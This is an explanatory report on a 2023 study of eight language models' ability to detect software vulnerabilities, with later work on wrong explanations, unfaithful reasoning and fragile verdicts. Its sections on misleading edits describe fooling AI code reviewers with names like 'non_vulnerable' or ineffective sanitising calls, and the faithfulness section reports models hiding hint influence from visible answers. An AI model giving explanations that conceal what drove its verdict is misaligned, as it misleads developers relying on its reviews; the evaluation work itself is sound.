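# Gianluca Stringhini on wrong explanations and fragile verdicts when language models look for security flaws

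## The study and how it tested the models

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to make the program do something it should not, such as reveal a database or run the attacker's own commands. Programmers have long looked for vulnerabilities with static analysis tools, which scan source code for insecure patterns without running it. The precise tools cover few kinds of flaw, while the broad ones raise so many false alarms that developers lose time and patience. Once large language models could read and write code, an obvious next step was to paste in a function and ask whether it was safe.

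Gianluca Stringhini is the last author of an early, detailed test of that idea. He is a computer engineer on the faculty of Boston University and one of the directors of its Security Lab. Most of his research concerns harmful activity online, and his university profile, *Gianluca Stringhini*, lists malware, fraud, influence operations and coordinated harassment. In the test, reported in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) tried eight language models on 228 pieces of code, using an automated framework they named SecLLMHolmes.

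Saad Ullah of Boston University led the paper. His co-authors are Mingji Han, Ayse Coskun and Stringhini, also at Boston University, Saurabh Pujar at IBM Research and Hammond Pearce at UNSW Sydney. They posted a first version in December 2023 under a blunter title, *Can Large Language Models Identify And Reason About Security Vulnerabilities? Not Yet*. They presented it at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the field's main conferences, and posted the latest revision that July. Stringhini's lab page lists the paper among his selected publications without comment, so this report treats the paper's claims as the joint view of all six authors.

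Two of the study's results are harder to interpret than an error rate. Models sometimes gave the correct verdict (a yes-or-no answer on whether the code contains a particular vulnerability) but explained it wrongly. Their verdicts also sometimes changed after edits that didn't affect the code's behaviour, such as renaming a function. Interpreting either result depends on what the models were shown and how informative a correct verdict was.

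### Models, code and prompts

Ullah and colleagues accessed all eight models on 7 October 2023. Four ran on company servers: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and two chat models built on Google's PaLM2, chat-bison and codechat-bison. The researchers ran the other four themselves: Meta's Code Llama in three sizes (7, 13 and 34 billion parameters) and StarChat-beta. All eight are now outdated. The benchmark *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) sets harder tasks than the 2023 models were given, each requiring a working demonstration of a real vulnerability in a complicated system. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 solved 58% of them.

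The authors wrote 48 of the 228 pieces of code by hand. They chose eight types of flaw from the 2023 list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. The programs for six types were in C, and these flaws included writing past the end of a block of memory and using memory after releasing it. The programs for the other two types were in Python. For each type, the authors wrote three vulnerable programs and a patched version of each, with the vulnerability repaired. Easy programs had one function and fewer than 30 lines. Medium programs were longer and took more input from the user. Hard programs spread the problem over several functions that were harmless individually but unsafe together.

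Another 30 pieces came from the Linux kernel and three other open-source projects. They consisted of 15 publicly reported vulnerabilities and their patched versions. All the reports date from 2023, after the training data of every tested model ended, so no model could have memorised them. Many of the files were too long for the models to take in, so the researchers removed comments and any functions that neither call the vulnerable function nor are called by it. One file shrank from about 12,300 lines to 117, which made the model's task easier, since a human reviewer would first have to find those 117 lines. The remaining 150 pieces were code edited to change names, spacing or library calls.

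The study used 17 prompts that told the model which type of flaw to look for. The simplest supplied the code and asked whether it contained that flaw, such as an out-of-bounds write. Others cast the model as a security expert, added MITRE's definition of the flaw, or asked for step-by-step reasoning. One step-by-step prompt laid out a routine that earlier research had observed among human experts: get an overview of the code, pick out the parts that could be dangerous, examine each in detail, and then decide. Nine prompts were zero-shot, meaning they contained no worked examples. The other eight were few-shot, with examples of vulnerable and patched code for the same flaw type and the reasoning for each.

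Each model received 816 questions, which paired each of 48 hand-written pieces of code with each of 17 prompts. For these main tests, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero because a pilot had shown that this made answers more consistent from run to run, though not perfectly so. GPT-4, one of the eight models tested, then read every response and extracted the verdict and a summary of the explanation, for comparison with a human-written one.

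### A worked example: `encode_input`

One of the medium programs is a short C function called `encode_input`. It takes text from a user and replaces characters that have a special meaning in web pages. An ampersand becomes `&amp;` (five characters), and the angle brackets `<` and `>` become `&lt;` and `&gt;` (four characters each). The function copies everything else unchanged.

The result goes into a buffer, a block of memory of fixed size. Whoever writes code like this is assuming that no character grows by more than a factor of four, because the buffer holds 4 × 32 + 1 = 129 bytes, with the extra byte for the marker that ends a piece of text in C. The function also refuses any input of 32 characters or more, which leaves 31 as the longest it will process. For an input with *a* ampersands, *b* angle brackets and *c* other characters, the output takes up

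5*a* + 4*b* + *c* + 1 bytes, where *a* + *b* + *c* is at most 31.

An input of 25 ampersands needs 126 bytes and fits in the buffer, but 26 ampersands need 131, two more than the buffer has. The full 31 need 156, so the last 27 bytes are written to the memory after the buffer. C does not prevent this out-of-bounds write, the weakness at the top of MITRE's 2023 list. An attacker who controls what is written there may be able to crash the program or take it over. Mixed inputs can also overflow the buffer. Five ampersands and 26 angle brackets, for example, need 130 bytes. Thirty-one angle brackets alone need 125 and fit, so a programmer who tested the function only with those would see nothing wrong.

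The example is a good one because the code looks careful. It checks the input's length, uses a buffer about four times as long as the longest input, and calls no notoriously dangerous library function. To find the vulnerability, a reader has to count the five characters that replace an ampersand and notice that the buffer allows for only four. Reserving five bytes per input character would fix it.

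### How much a correct verdict is worth

Ullah and colleagues ran the plain prompt ten times on `encode_input` and ten times on its patched version, at temperature zero. The two PaLM2 models and the largest Code Llama called both versions vulnerable in every run, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 called both safe in every run. All five models therefore scored 50% on this pair without telling the two versions apart.

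A model that ignores the code scores 50% on average on any set that pairs vulnerable programs with their patched versions. If it answers "vulnerable" with probability *p*, it is right about a vulnerable program with probability *p* and about a patched one with probability 1 − *p*, and these average to one half for every value of *p*. A model that always answers "vulnerable" therefore scores 50%, and so does one that never does. On the 48 hand-written programs, a model with no skill would average 24 correct verdicts.

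A model that always says yes does better on some other scores. Many papers report F1, which combines the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, calculate that flagging everything in a balanced set gives an F1 of 0.67. They recommend scoring whole pairs, with credit only when the model flags the vulnerable version and clears the patched one. On that measure, the always-yes model gets zero and random guessing gets 25%.

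Ullah and colleagues counted single verdicts, so 24 is the number to compare with. These are the correct verdicts out of 48 for the plain prompt and for whichever of the 17 prompts gave each model its highest count:

| Model | Plain prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 43 |
| chat-bison (PaLM2) | 22 | 37 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26 | 36 |
| codechat-bison (PaLM2) | 26 | 31 |
| Code Llama 34B | 29 | 31 |
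| StarChat-beta | 24 | 30 |
| Code Llama 13B | 26 | 29 |
| Code Llama 7B | 23 | 27 |

A fair coin tossed 48 times comes up heads between 17 and 31 times in about 97% of trials. Every number in the plain-prompt column is inside that range, GPT-4's included. So are the best counts of the bottom five models, even though picking the best of 17 prompts after the fact flatters them. (For codechat-bison the count is a little unfair. It declined to answer a quarter of the questions when the prompt contained worked examples, and with one such prompt it got 27 right of the 36 it did answer.)

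GPT-4's score of 43 is well above chance. It got this score with four different prompts, all containing worked examples of the same flaw type. Copying from those examples can't be the whole explanation, because it also scored 41 with a zero-shot prompt that included the human experts' routine. GPT-4, the best 2023 model, could judge most of these small programs correctly when the prompt walked it through the work, but did hardly better than chance when simply asked. The set is small, though, and *SV-TrustEval-C* (2025), a later benchmark covering 82 types of flaw, criticises the study for relying on just 48 hand-written samples.

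Most of the models did especially badly on patched code. One hard Python program builds a database query in one function and passes the query and the user's data separately to a library that makes the data safe, so nobody can insert database commands through the login form. None of the models followed the data through the two functions, and GPT-4 reported a vulnerability that was not there. Models also frequently flagged patched code from real projects as vulnerable, and the worked examples that had helped so much on the hand-written programs did not help on this code.

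Such false alarms are a bigger problem in practice than a balanced test suggests. In a program with 1,000 functions of which ten are vulnerable, a tool that flags everything produces 990 false alarms, but would still score 50% on pairs. Ullah and colleagues give false alarms as a main reason the models were not ready for use. Their summary that all the models had a high rate of false alarms is a bit too sweeping when applied to a single prompt, since GPT-4 missed a real vulnerability in `encode_input` with the plain prompt.

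Newer models still do poorly on the paired test. Cichoń and Dmitruk reran 33 of the study's pairs on seven newer models. GPT-5.2 judged both versions correctly in two pairs (6%), the lowest score, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in eight (24%), the highest. Claude Opus 4.8 managed five (15%). These counts are too small for the ranking to mean much. The test was also harder in one respect, because the single prompt asked whether the function had any security vulnerability, whereas Ullah and colleagues had named the flaw to look for. In a larger test from the same work, on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions, 64 of 68 models gave both versions the same verdict more often than they would have if they had judged each version independently. The verdict depended mostly on the code that the two versions share and little on the repair.

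## Correct verdicts with wrong explanations

A programmer who gets a warning about a function also needs to know what to fix, so Ullah and colleagues scored the models' explanations as well as their verdicts. They asked codechat-bison the plain question about `encode_input` ten times at temperature 0.2, the recommended setting, and nine of the ten answers were a correct "yes". The first answer had the right verdict, but its explanation was that the code never checks whether the input is too long for the buffer. The function does check the length, and the answer leaves out the real problem, which is that the function replaces an ampersand with five characters. A programmer who followed this explanation would add a check that every permitted input already passes, and the overflow would still be there.

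The fifth answer was "no", with the equally bad explanation that the code is safe because a variable tracks the current position in the buffer and goes up with each character copied. The variable does do that, but nothing in the function stops it at the end of the buffer.

### Scoring the explanations

The authors had too many explanations to mark by hand, so they automated the marking, which required reference explanations for comparison. Three security experts, including the lead author, split a random 48 of the 228 pieces of code between them and wrote about 100 words on each, using MITRE's documentation as a guide. They discussed each other's work until they reached a consensus (Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.93). The lead author then wrote the other 180 reference explanations.

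Three measures compared each reference with GPT-4's summary of the model's explanation, which ran to at most 100 words and left out extras such as suggested repairs:

- ROUGE scores the overlap in words and short phrases. A score above 0.34 counted as a match.
- For cosine similarity, an OpenAI model turned each text into a vector, a long list of numbers. The score for vectors *u* and *v* is *u*·*v* / (|*u*| |*v*|), which is 1 when they point the same way. A score above 0.84 counted as a match.
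- GPT-4 answered yes or no to whether the two explanations agreed.

An explanation counted as correct if at least two of the three measures found a match.

The vote is fairly crude, because ROUGE and cosine similarity both score a text higher for being on the right subject, and together they can outvote GPT-4. Codechat-bison's wrong explanation of `encode_input`, for example, mentions a buffer, its allocated size, an input string and an out-of-bounds write, all of which a correct explanation would probably mention too. The authors checked 50 pairs by hand and found that GPT-4 alone had judged 48 correctly. In 100 examples marked by the full vote, they found seven where two measures had agreed on a wrong result. These samples are small, but the vote doesn't look like an improvement on GPT-4 alone.

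### How often right verdicts had wrong reasons

The paper reports these counts for the five main models, over all 17 prompts and 48 hand-written programs. The last column is the share of correct verdicts that had wrong explanations.

| Model | Answers with reasons | Right verdict, right reasons | Right verdict, wrong reasons | Wrong verdict, wrong reasons | Wrong verdict, right reasons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
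| GPT-4 | 810 of 810 | 612 | 14 | 168 | 16 | 2.2% |
| codechat-bison | 680 of 719 | 368 | 25 | 266 | 21 | 6.4% |
| chat-bison | 724 of 782 | 406 | 32 | 270 | 16 | 7.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 788 of 800 | 464 | 40 | 259 | 25 | 7.9% |
| Code Llama 34B | 814 of 814 | 391 | 34 | 358 | 31 | 8.0% |

Across all five models, 145 of 2,386 right verdicts (6%) had wrong reasons, which is close to the marking's own error rate of seven in 100. The authors describe those seven errors as false positives, which presumably means that wrong explanations passed as correct. If the same happened to 7% of GPT-4's 810 explanations, about 57 would have passed wrongly, four times the 14 in the table, and its share of right verdicts with wrong reasons would be nearer 11% than 2%. This figure is rough, because the authors picked the 100 examples by hand and don't report how often a correct explanation failed. Even so, the table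 isn't enough to show whether GPT-4 was really better than the other models at this.

The paper is inconsistent about how common the problem was. Ullah and colleagues write in the introduction that even when models correctly identify a vulnerability, their reasoning is "often incorrect", but in the results section they write that verdict and reasoning align in the "vast majority" of cases. The table supports the results section, since both were right or both were wrong in 93% of the explained answers. In the first version, they concluded that "in many cases" the answers might lack correct reasoning. By July 2024 they had added the column for wrong verdicts with wrong reasons and changed the phrase to "in certain cases", which fits the numbers better, but they left "often incorrect" in the introduction.

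The table is also poor evidence that the models understand the flaws. Code Llama 34B was right in only 52% of its answers, hardly better than always answering yes, yet 92% of its correct verdicts came with reasons that passed. The prompt named the type of flaw, so a model that always answers yes and then gives a standard account of that flaw will often match the reference when the flaw is present.

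GPT-4 did the same thing in another of the study's experiments. The researchers tested it on the hard out-of-bounds write program and its patched version, running each ten times at each of six temperature settings, using a prompt with no worked examples. GPT-4 called the vulnerable version vulnerable in all 60 runs, and all 60 explanations passed. It also called the patched version vulnerable in all 60 runs, so it failed to notice the repair even though it had explained the flaw correctly every time.

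### Newer models on real code

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, found a much larger share of wrong reasons. They tested ten models, including GPT-3.5 and newer ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, on the vulnerable and patched code for 114 publicly reported vulnerabilities in real projects. One prompt gave the code and its context, such as the functions that call it. A second prompt also named the type of flaw. Every model had to give a verdict and a root cause, and GPT-5 compared the root cause with a reference.

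GPT-5 had also drafted the references from the bug reports, the repairs and the developers' discussions. As a check against circularity, two of the authors worked out the cause of 100 of the 114 vulnerabilities without seeing the drafts, and they agreed with the draft every time. Human reviewers settled the other 14, where the evidence had been unclear.

The models gave 2,394 correct verdicts, but gave the wrong root cause for 725 of them (30.3%). The share was 34.6% with the basic prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the flaw. A hand check of 400 explanations found that 9% of GPT-5's fail marks and 1.5% of its pass marks were wrong. Correcting for both kinds of error only lowers the 30.3% to about 29%, so this result, unlike the 6% from 2023, is much larger than the known marking error.

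Some cases were worse than the average. With the basic prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable functions but named the right cause in fewer than 10%. It therefore gave the wrong cause for at least seven in eight of its correct detections. Verdicts were also poor overall, with 2,394 of 4,560 (52.5%) correct, barely above chance.

These results don't show that models got worse at explaining between 2023 and 2026, because the studies differed in their code, prompts and marking. A hand-written program of 30 lines has few places where a flaw could be, while a real function has many operations that look suspicious. Many of the earlier study's prompts also included worked examples, which gave the models an explanation to imitate. Lu and colleagues marked more strictly, too. They failed an explanation if it blamed the wrong variable, function or check, or if it was too generic,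 whereas a text could pass the 2023 vote by using the right vocabulary.

Their opening example, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, would be hard to catch with a vote based on vocabulary. A function copies an address with `strncpy`, a C library call that takes a maximum length, and in one branch the call reads past the end of the source. The model correctly called the function vulnerable, but it attributed the flaw to a later call to `sprintf`, which writes formatted text, and described the faulty `strncpy` as good practice. A developer who trusted this report would rewrite the harmless `sprintf` call and leave the out-of-bounds read in place.

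Coding agents that can fetch more of a project's code may do better. In an exploratory test, Lu and colleagues gave Claude Code and Codex the basic prompt. Claude Code scored 78% and Codex 81% on the team's version of F1, which counts a detection only if the stated cause is also correct. The team leaves a proper evaluation of agents to later work.

Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, checked the steps of an explanation as well as its conclusion. They had six models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 5, fill in a structured record of which pointers each function uses, where it allocates and frees memory, in what order, and what follows from this. A program then compared most of the record with the source code. Errors were about as common in records with right verdicts as in those with wrong ones. Whether the verdict was right or wrong, 39% of the records had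 an error in how memory changes state (from allocated to freed, for example). The conclusion did not fit the model's own steps in 64% of the records with right verdicts and 59% of those with wrong ones.

These percentages are not comparable with the 30% above, because a record can fail for omitting one operation even if the main point is correct. Hu and colleagues write in their abstract that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, citing a manual audit of four models, but the audit's table doesn't support this. It shows unverifiable claims in 19% to 34% of responses, depending on the model. The figure near 60% is for Sonnet 5, which referred to outside facts, such as earlier bug reports, in 44% of its responses and got about 60% of those references wrong.

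Their comparison of marking methods is relevant to the 2023 study, which used GPT-4 as a marker. When a language model judged ordinary written explanations as a whole, it found no fault in 87% of the cases where the program had found an error in the structured record. The program's strictness may explain some of that gap, but the gap also suggests that language models easily miss errors in fluent explanations, which is another reason to treat the 6% as a low estimate.

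### Different verdicts on the same question

Codechat-bison gave its opposite verdicts on `encode_input` at temperature 0.2, where some variation is expected. Ullah and colleagues found that at temperature 0, codechat-bison, GPT-3.5 and Code Llama 34B were consistent on the pilot programs, but chat-bison and GPT-4 were not.

At temperature zero, GPT-4's verdicts on `encode_input` varied between prompts and between runs of the same prompt. It always missed the flaw with the plain prompt, but found it in eight runs out of ten when the prompt also cast it as a helpful assistant. When the prompt cast it as a security expert instead, it found the flaw in two runs out of ten, and in four with a variant of the expert prompt that left out the explicit question. With one prompt that contained worked examples it found the flaw in none of ten runs, and with another it found it in four. On the patched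 version, GPT-4 was right in 59 of 60 runs across the same six prompts, so nearly all the inconsistency was in whether it reported the real flaw.

Other programs gave steadier results. On a medium SQL injection pair (where the danger is that a user inserts database commands), GPT-4 changed its answer only once in 120 runs at temperature zero. But the main test used one answer per question, and for a program like `encode_input` that answer could depend on chance. Presumably, some of the verdicts in the table above would have been reversed on a second attempt, and their explanations would have changed to match.

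### Correct explanations and faithful ones

Ullah and colleagues call this faithful reasoning, which they define as giving the right reasoning for the right answer, or vice versa. Most later research calls stated reasoning "faithful" if it reports what actually produced the answer. An explanation can be correct without being faithful in this later sense. For example, a model might answer "vulnerable" because a certain function name appeared in many insecure programs it was trained on, then give a textbook account of the flaw that happens to be true. A wrong explanation can also be faithful. Codechat-bison may have overlooked the length limit in `encode_input`, in which case its wrong explanation accurately reported how it reached "yes".

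The study's scoring can't distinguish these cases because it compares the explanation with the code, not with what happened inside the model. The share of wrong explanations, whether low or high, is therefore no evidence of whether the explanations were faithful to how the model reached its verdicts.

The cases with right reasons and a wrong verdict are a partial exception. One program checks a user's text before passing it to the command line, where a semicolon separates one command from the next. The check rejects semicolons but allows other symbols that serve a similar purpose, such as `|` and `&&`. Chat-bison identified this gap and wrote that command injection was possible, meaning that a user could add their own commands. Its verdict was still that the code was safe, so the verdict did not come from that analysis. The table has 109 such cases across the five models, though the marking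 is rough enough that some are probably errors.

In one example, writing out the steps seems to have helped GPT-3.5. A function opens a file and reads from it without checking that it opened successfully, so it can crash on a null pointer, an address that leads nowhere. When asked directly whether the code had this flaw, the model said no and gave no explanation. When the prompt set out the steps that human experts follow, the model listed the calls that could fail, identified the one that the code doesn't check, and gave the right verdict. The longer prompt also cast the model as an expert, which may explain part of the improvement.

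### Testing faithfulness with planted hints

To test whether a model's explanation reports what produced its answer, researchers need cases where they already know part of the cause. They can create these by asking a model a question, asking it again with a misleading hint added, and keeping the cases where the hint changed the answer. The hint must have influenced those answers, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

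*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) applies this to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write a long stretch of "thinking" before the answer that the user sees. It reports 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer. The models mentioned the hint only in the thinking in 55.4% of these cases, only in the visible answer in 0.5%, in both in about 32%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the visible answers would have missed the hint's influence about two times in three, and someone who also read the thinking would have missed it about one time in eight. The chat models of 2023 wrote no separate thinking, so people could check only their visible explanations.

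Mentioning a hint doesn't by itself make an explanation faithful, because a model may reject the hint in its reasoning and then give the hinted answer anyway. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses three other language models to judge whether the reasoning depends on the hint. Reasoning that mentions the hint only to dismiss it, question it or check it independently doesn't count as faithful. This standard is stricter than looking for a mention, so figures based on the two shouldn't be compared directly.

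The 816 questions behind the table contained no planted hints, so they can't be used for this kind of test. In code, an obvious hint to plant would be a misleading function name or a library call with a reputation for being safe.

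## Verdicts that changed when names, spacing or library calls changed

Ullah and colleagues planted misleading names and library calls in their programs. They made 150 edited pieces of code with 13 kinds of edit, seven trivial and six misleading. They counted how many fewer verdicts and explanations were correct after each edit, but not how often an explanation mentioned the planted cue's influence.

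The researchers made seven trivial edits, one at a time, to each of the 12 programs for out-of-bounds writes (in C) and SQL injection (in Python), which produced 84 cases. They gave random names to the function's parameters, gave a random name to the function itself, inserted code that can never run, put random code in comments, added spaces, added a useless function, and added line breaks. None of these edits changes what a program does, as long as the extra spaces in Python stay out of the indentation.

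The misleading edits make up the other 66 cases:

- In 12 C programs, they renamed variables to `buffer` and then asked about buffer overflows.
- In 12 patched programs, they gave functions the name `vulnerable`.
- In 12 vulnerable programs, they gave functions the name `non_vulnerable`.
- To 12 C programs, they added safe uses of `strcpy` and `strcat`, two functions for copying and joining text that are notorious for causing overflows.
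- To nine vulnerable programs, they added sanitising functions, which programmers use to make input harmless, in places where they did not fix the vulnerability.
- To nine programs, they added macros (shorthand that the compiler expands) with names like those of safe functions and dangerous functions inside.

Renaming doesn't change what a program does. The added library calls do run, so the program no longer does exactly the same thing, but the authors intended the correct verdict to stay the same.

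The macros are harder to classify. One of them turns `STRNCPY(dest, src, n)` into `strcpy(dest, src)`, so a call that appears to copy at most `n` characters ignores the limit. If the program already called `strcpy`, the compiled code is unchanged. But if it called the real `strncpy`, the edit removed a working limit and may have created an overflow. In that case, changing the verdict to "vulnerable" would be correct. Ullah and colleagues don't state whether the nine programs were vulnerable or patched. This matters little for GPT-4, because the edit changed only three of its verdicts across three prompts.

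### What each edit cost

The researchers tried every edit with the plain prompt, the model's best zero-shot prompt and its best few-shot prompt. They counted a loss when the verdict was right on the original program but wrong on the edited one. Each cell below gives the losses for those three prompts, in that order.

| Edit | Cases | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | chat-bison | codechat-bison | Code Llama 34B |
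|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven trivial edits | 84 | 0, 12, 0 | 4, 0, 7 | 0, 6, 13 | 0, 6, 2 | 0, 0, 11 |
| Variables named `buffer` | 12 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Patched code named `vulnerable` | 12 | 1, 0, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 4, 4, 3 |
| Vulnerable code named `non_vulnerable` | 12 | 0, 3, 0 | 1, 0, 3 | 8, 4, 8 | 9, 7, 1 | 9, 9, 3 |
| Safe `strcpy` or `strcat` added | 12 | 2, 0, 1 | 2, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
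| Ineffective sanitising function added | 9 | 0, 0, 5 | 0, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 4 | 1, 0, 6 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Misleading macros added | 9 | 2, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| All six misleading edits | 66 | 5, 3, 10 | 7, 7, 12 | 9, 9, 19 | 15, 13, 12 | 17, 17, 8 |

GPT-4 lost verdicts to trivial edits with only one prompt, the zero-shot prompt that lays out the human experts' routine. StarChat-beta was the most fragile of the three weaker models. With its few-shot prompt, it lost 17 of 84 verdicts to trivial edits, including seven of 12 to unreachable code and six of 12 to line breaks.

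The misleading edits differed a lot in their effect. Ullah and colleagues write that renaming a variable to `buffer` leads models to report an overflow that isn't there, but across the five models and three prompts this edit turned only seven of 180 verdicts wrong. With the plain prompt, the name `non_vulnerable` turned eight or nine of 12 verdicts wrong for each of the two PaLM2 models and Code Llama 34B.

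Ineffective sanitising functions mostly fooled models that had been given worked examples. They fooled the five models in two of 45 cases with the plain prompt and 18 of 45 with the few-shot prompts, which contain worked examples. GPT-4 went from zero of nine to five of nine. This is probably because the worked examples included patched code. If a patch works by calling a sanitising function, the model may learn to look for that call without checking what the function does. If so, the prompts that raised GPT-4's score the most also made it easier to fool in this way.

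### The 17% and 26% in the abstract

According to the study's abstract, changing names or adding library functions can produce wrong answers in 26% of cases for PaLM2 and 17% for GPT-4. The authors don't explain how they calculated either rate.

The 17% matches the plain average of GPT-4's loss rates for the six misleading edits under its few-shot prompt. In the counts above, those rates were 0/12, 3/12, 0/12, 1/12, 5/9 and 1/9, which average 16.7%. Pooling the cases gives 10 out of 66, or 15%. The few-shot prompt was the worst of the three for these edits. Across all three prompts, GPT-4 lost 18 of 198 verdicts (9%).

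The same calculation gives 29% for chat-bison, 19% for codechat-bison and 24% for the two together, so it is unclear where the 26% for PaLM2 comes from. Both headline rates describe deliberately misleading edits, so they don't measure the chance that an ordinary renaming will change a verdict.

### Two examples on `encode_input`

Ullah and colleagues asked chat-bison about `encode_input`, the function that reserves too little room for ampersands. The model called the original code vulnerable. After the researchers added some whitespace near the end of the function, it answered that the buffer had enough space and the code was not vulnerable.

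The whitespace changed chat-bison's verdict from right to wrong, but its explanation was wrong both times. In the first answer, it said that an input of more than 32 characters could overflow the buffer, though the function refuses any input that long. Both answers also began with the false statement that the position in the buffer goes up by four for every character.

The added whitespace may not have caused the changed verdict. With the plain prompt, chat-bison lost no correct verdicts when spaces were added, so the example must come from one of its other two prompts. With one of those, the few-shot prompt, it had already called the unedited function safe in one run out of ten.

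In the other example, the researchers added library calls to the same function, `encode_input`. When they added a safe use of `strcat`, GPT-4 called the code vulnerable and gave `strcat` as the reason. When they added `strncat`, a version that takes a length limit, GPT-4 called the code safe. The researchers say the reputations of the two library functions swayed the model. The `strcat` result supports them, since GPT-4's explanation identified the harmless call as the problem. But `encode_input` was already vulnerable, so that verdict was right for a wrong reason. The "safe" verdict may not have been a change, because GPT-4 also called the unedited function safe in all ten runs of the plain prompt.

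A count of lost verdicts misses cases like the one with `strcat`. The study also counted lost explanations, and `strcpy` and `strcat` had a much larger effect on those. Under its three prompts, GPT-4 lost two, zero and one correct verdicts to this edit, but seven, two and five correct explanations. Across all five models, the totals were 12 verdicts and 47 explanations out of 180. The explanation counts are noisy. Code Llama 34B's plain prompt was also its best zero-shot prompt, so the study lists it twice, once with three lost explanations for this edit and once with five. Noise of that size can't explain the gap between lost verdicts and lost explanations. The study's claim that all models would call a safe use of `strcat` vulnerable is still too strong, since GPT-4 with its few-shot prompt kept all but one of its correct verdicts.

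### Cues, chance and what the count leaves out

These results may show surface pattern-matching, meaning that the models judged code by its names and familiar functions instead of by what it does. For the trivial edits, chance is a serious alternative explanation, because the researchers compared one answer on the original with one answer on each edited version, and GPT-4's verdicts varied between runs even at temperature zero.

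If GPT-4 judges a program correctly only half the time and happens to get the original right, it will get an average of 3.5 of the seven edited versions wrong, whatever the edits were. Three or four such programs among the 12 could account for all 12 of its losses. With some prompts, GPT-4 was roughly this inconsistent on `encode_input`. Rerunning the unedited programs as many times as the edited ones would have shown how many losses to expect without any edit, but the study has no such comparison for these tests.

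Extra spaces would also be a strange thing for a pattern-matcher to treat as a sign that code is safe. If adding them really does change a verdict, it seems more likely that the model was close to undecided and that any small change could have had the same effect. That is a good reason to distrust the verdict, but it doesn't show what the verdict was based on.

A model can have few losses without analyzing code soundly, because the study counted only correct verdicts that became wrong after an edit. A model that always answers "vulnerable" has no losses, since its answers never change. This largely explains why Code Llama 34B had no losses from trivial edits under the plain prompt. It was right on only seven of the 12 original programs, one more than a model that always answers "vulnerable", so 35 of the 84 cases started from a wrong verdict and could not count as losses. The study also didn't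 record edits that turned a wrong verdict into a right one, so the net effect on accuracy could be smaller than the losses suggest.

The evidence from `non_vulnerable` is much better. With the plain prompt, the trivial edit of giving functions random names turned no correct verdicts from chat-bison, codechat-bison or Code Llama 34B into wrong ones. The name `non_vulnerable` did so for eight, nine and nine of 12 programs, respectively. The two sets of programs weren't identical, but a difference this large must come mostly from what the name means rather than from renaming itself. Chance is an unlikely explanation for codechat-bison and Code Llama 34B, which had given the same verdict in every repeated run at temperature zero. Code Llama 34B also tended to answer "vulnerable", which should have helped it here because all 12 programs were vulnerable.

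Together, the two function-naming edits covered 24 programs, 12 patched and 12 vulnerable, for the same four types of flaw. With the plain prompt, Code Llama 34B had been right on 17 of the originals and codechat-bison on 14. When the functions were given misleading names, Code Llama 34B lost 13 of its correct verdicts and codechat-bison lost 12.

Programmers choose names to tell readers what a function does, so names are some evidence of how code behaves. A human reviewer who sees a call to `escape_html` will often assume that it escapes HTML. Random renaming removes this information, so a small loss of accuracy afterwards wouldn't be irrational. Names are weaker evidence when the reviewer can see the whole function and has to decide whether it contains a particular flaw. Anyone can name a function `non_vulnerable`, including an attacker trying to get a flaw past an automated reviewer.

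"Surface pattern-matching" fairly describes how three of the models responded to the name. It fits GPT-4 less well, because GPT-4 lost no verdicts to `non_vulnerable` with two of its prompts and three with the other, though ineffective sanitising functions did lead to wrong verdicts when it had worked examples. I would not conclude that weak models in general rely on names, because GPT-3.5 was hardly better than chance with the plain prompt and yet lost only one verdict to `non_vulnerable`.

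### What the explanations leave out

A misleading name can also test whether a model's explanation includes what influenced its verdict. If a model consistently calls a function vulnerable under a neutral name and safe under the name `non_vulnerable`, the name is part of the cause of the second verdict. An explanation that covers only buffer sizes and length checks omits that cause, and a developer reading it couldn't tell that the name mattered.

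Ullah and colleagues did not count how often this happened. With the plain prompt alone, the name `non_vulnerable` led to 26 lost verdicts in chat-bison, codechat-bison and Code Llama 34B, and they could have checked each one. A mention of `non_vulnerable` wouldn't be enough, because that is the function's name, and they would also need repeated runs to rule out verdicts that changed by chance.

The few answers the researchers print suggest that whether a model's explanation reveals what swayed it might depend on the cue. GPT-4 explicitly blamed `strcat`. Code Llama 34B changed its verdict to safe after the researchers added an ineffective call to `escape` to a web program, and it gave the call as its reason. Both explanations are wrong about the code, but they seem to identify what swayed the model. A model may be less likely to mention a function name that influenced it, because a name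 is a less respectable reason than a library call in a security review. None of the printed answers comes from a renamed function, so this is only a guess.

### Later tests with edited code

*SV-TrustEval-C* tests a different kind of edit, one that changes which parts of a program run. The researchers started with 377 files of synthetic C code, each containing a safe and an unsafe function, and wrapped the code in extra conditions. Depending on the conditions, the edited program runs the safe code, runs the unsafe code, or skips both and no longer does its job. The researchers then asked eleven models 9,401 multiple-choice questions based on these variants, some about how parts of the code affect one another.

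When asked which of the three outcomes an edited program would have, Llama 3.1 405B was right 45% of the time and GPT-4-turbo 42%. The other nine models scored between 32% and 37%, about what they would get by always giving the same answer. Many models leaned heavily towards answering "unsafe", even when the vulnerable code was in a branch that could never run. The models also had to choose the condition that would fix the vulnerability and keep the program working. In one code layout, GPT-4-turbo chose correctly 66% of the time, but less than 1% of the time after further branches were added. It often answered "unknown" to these questions.

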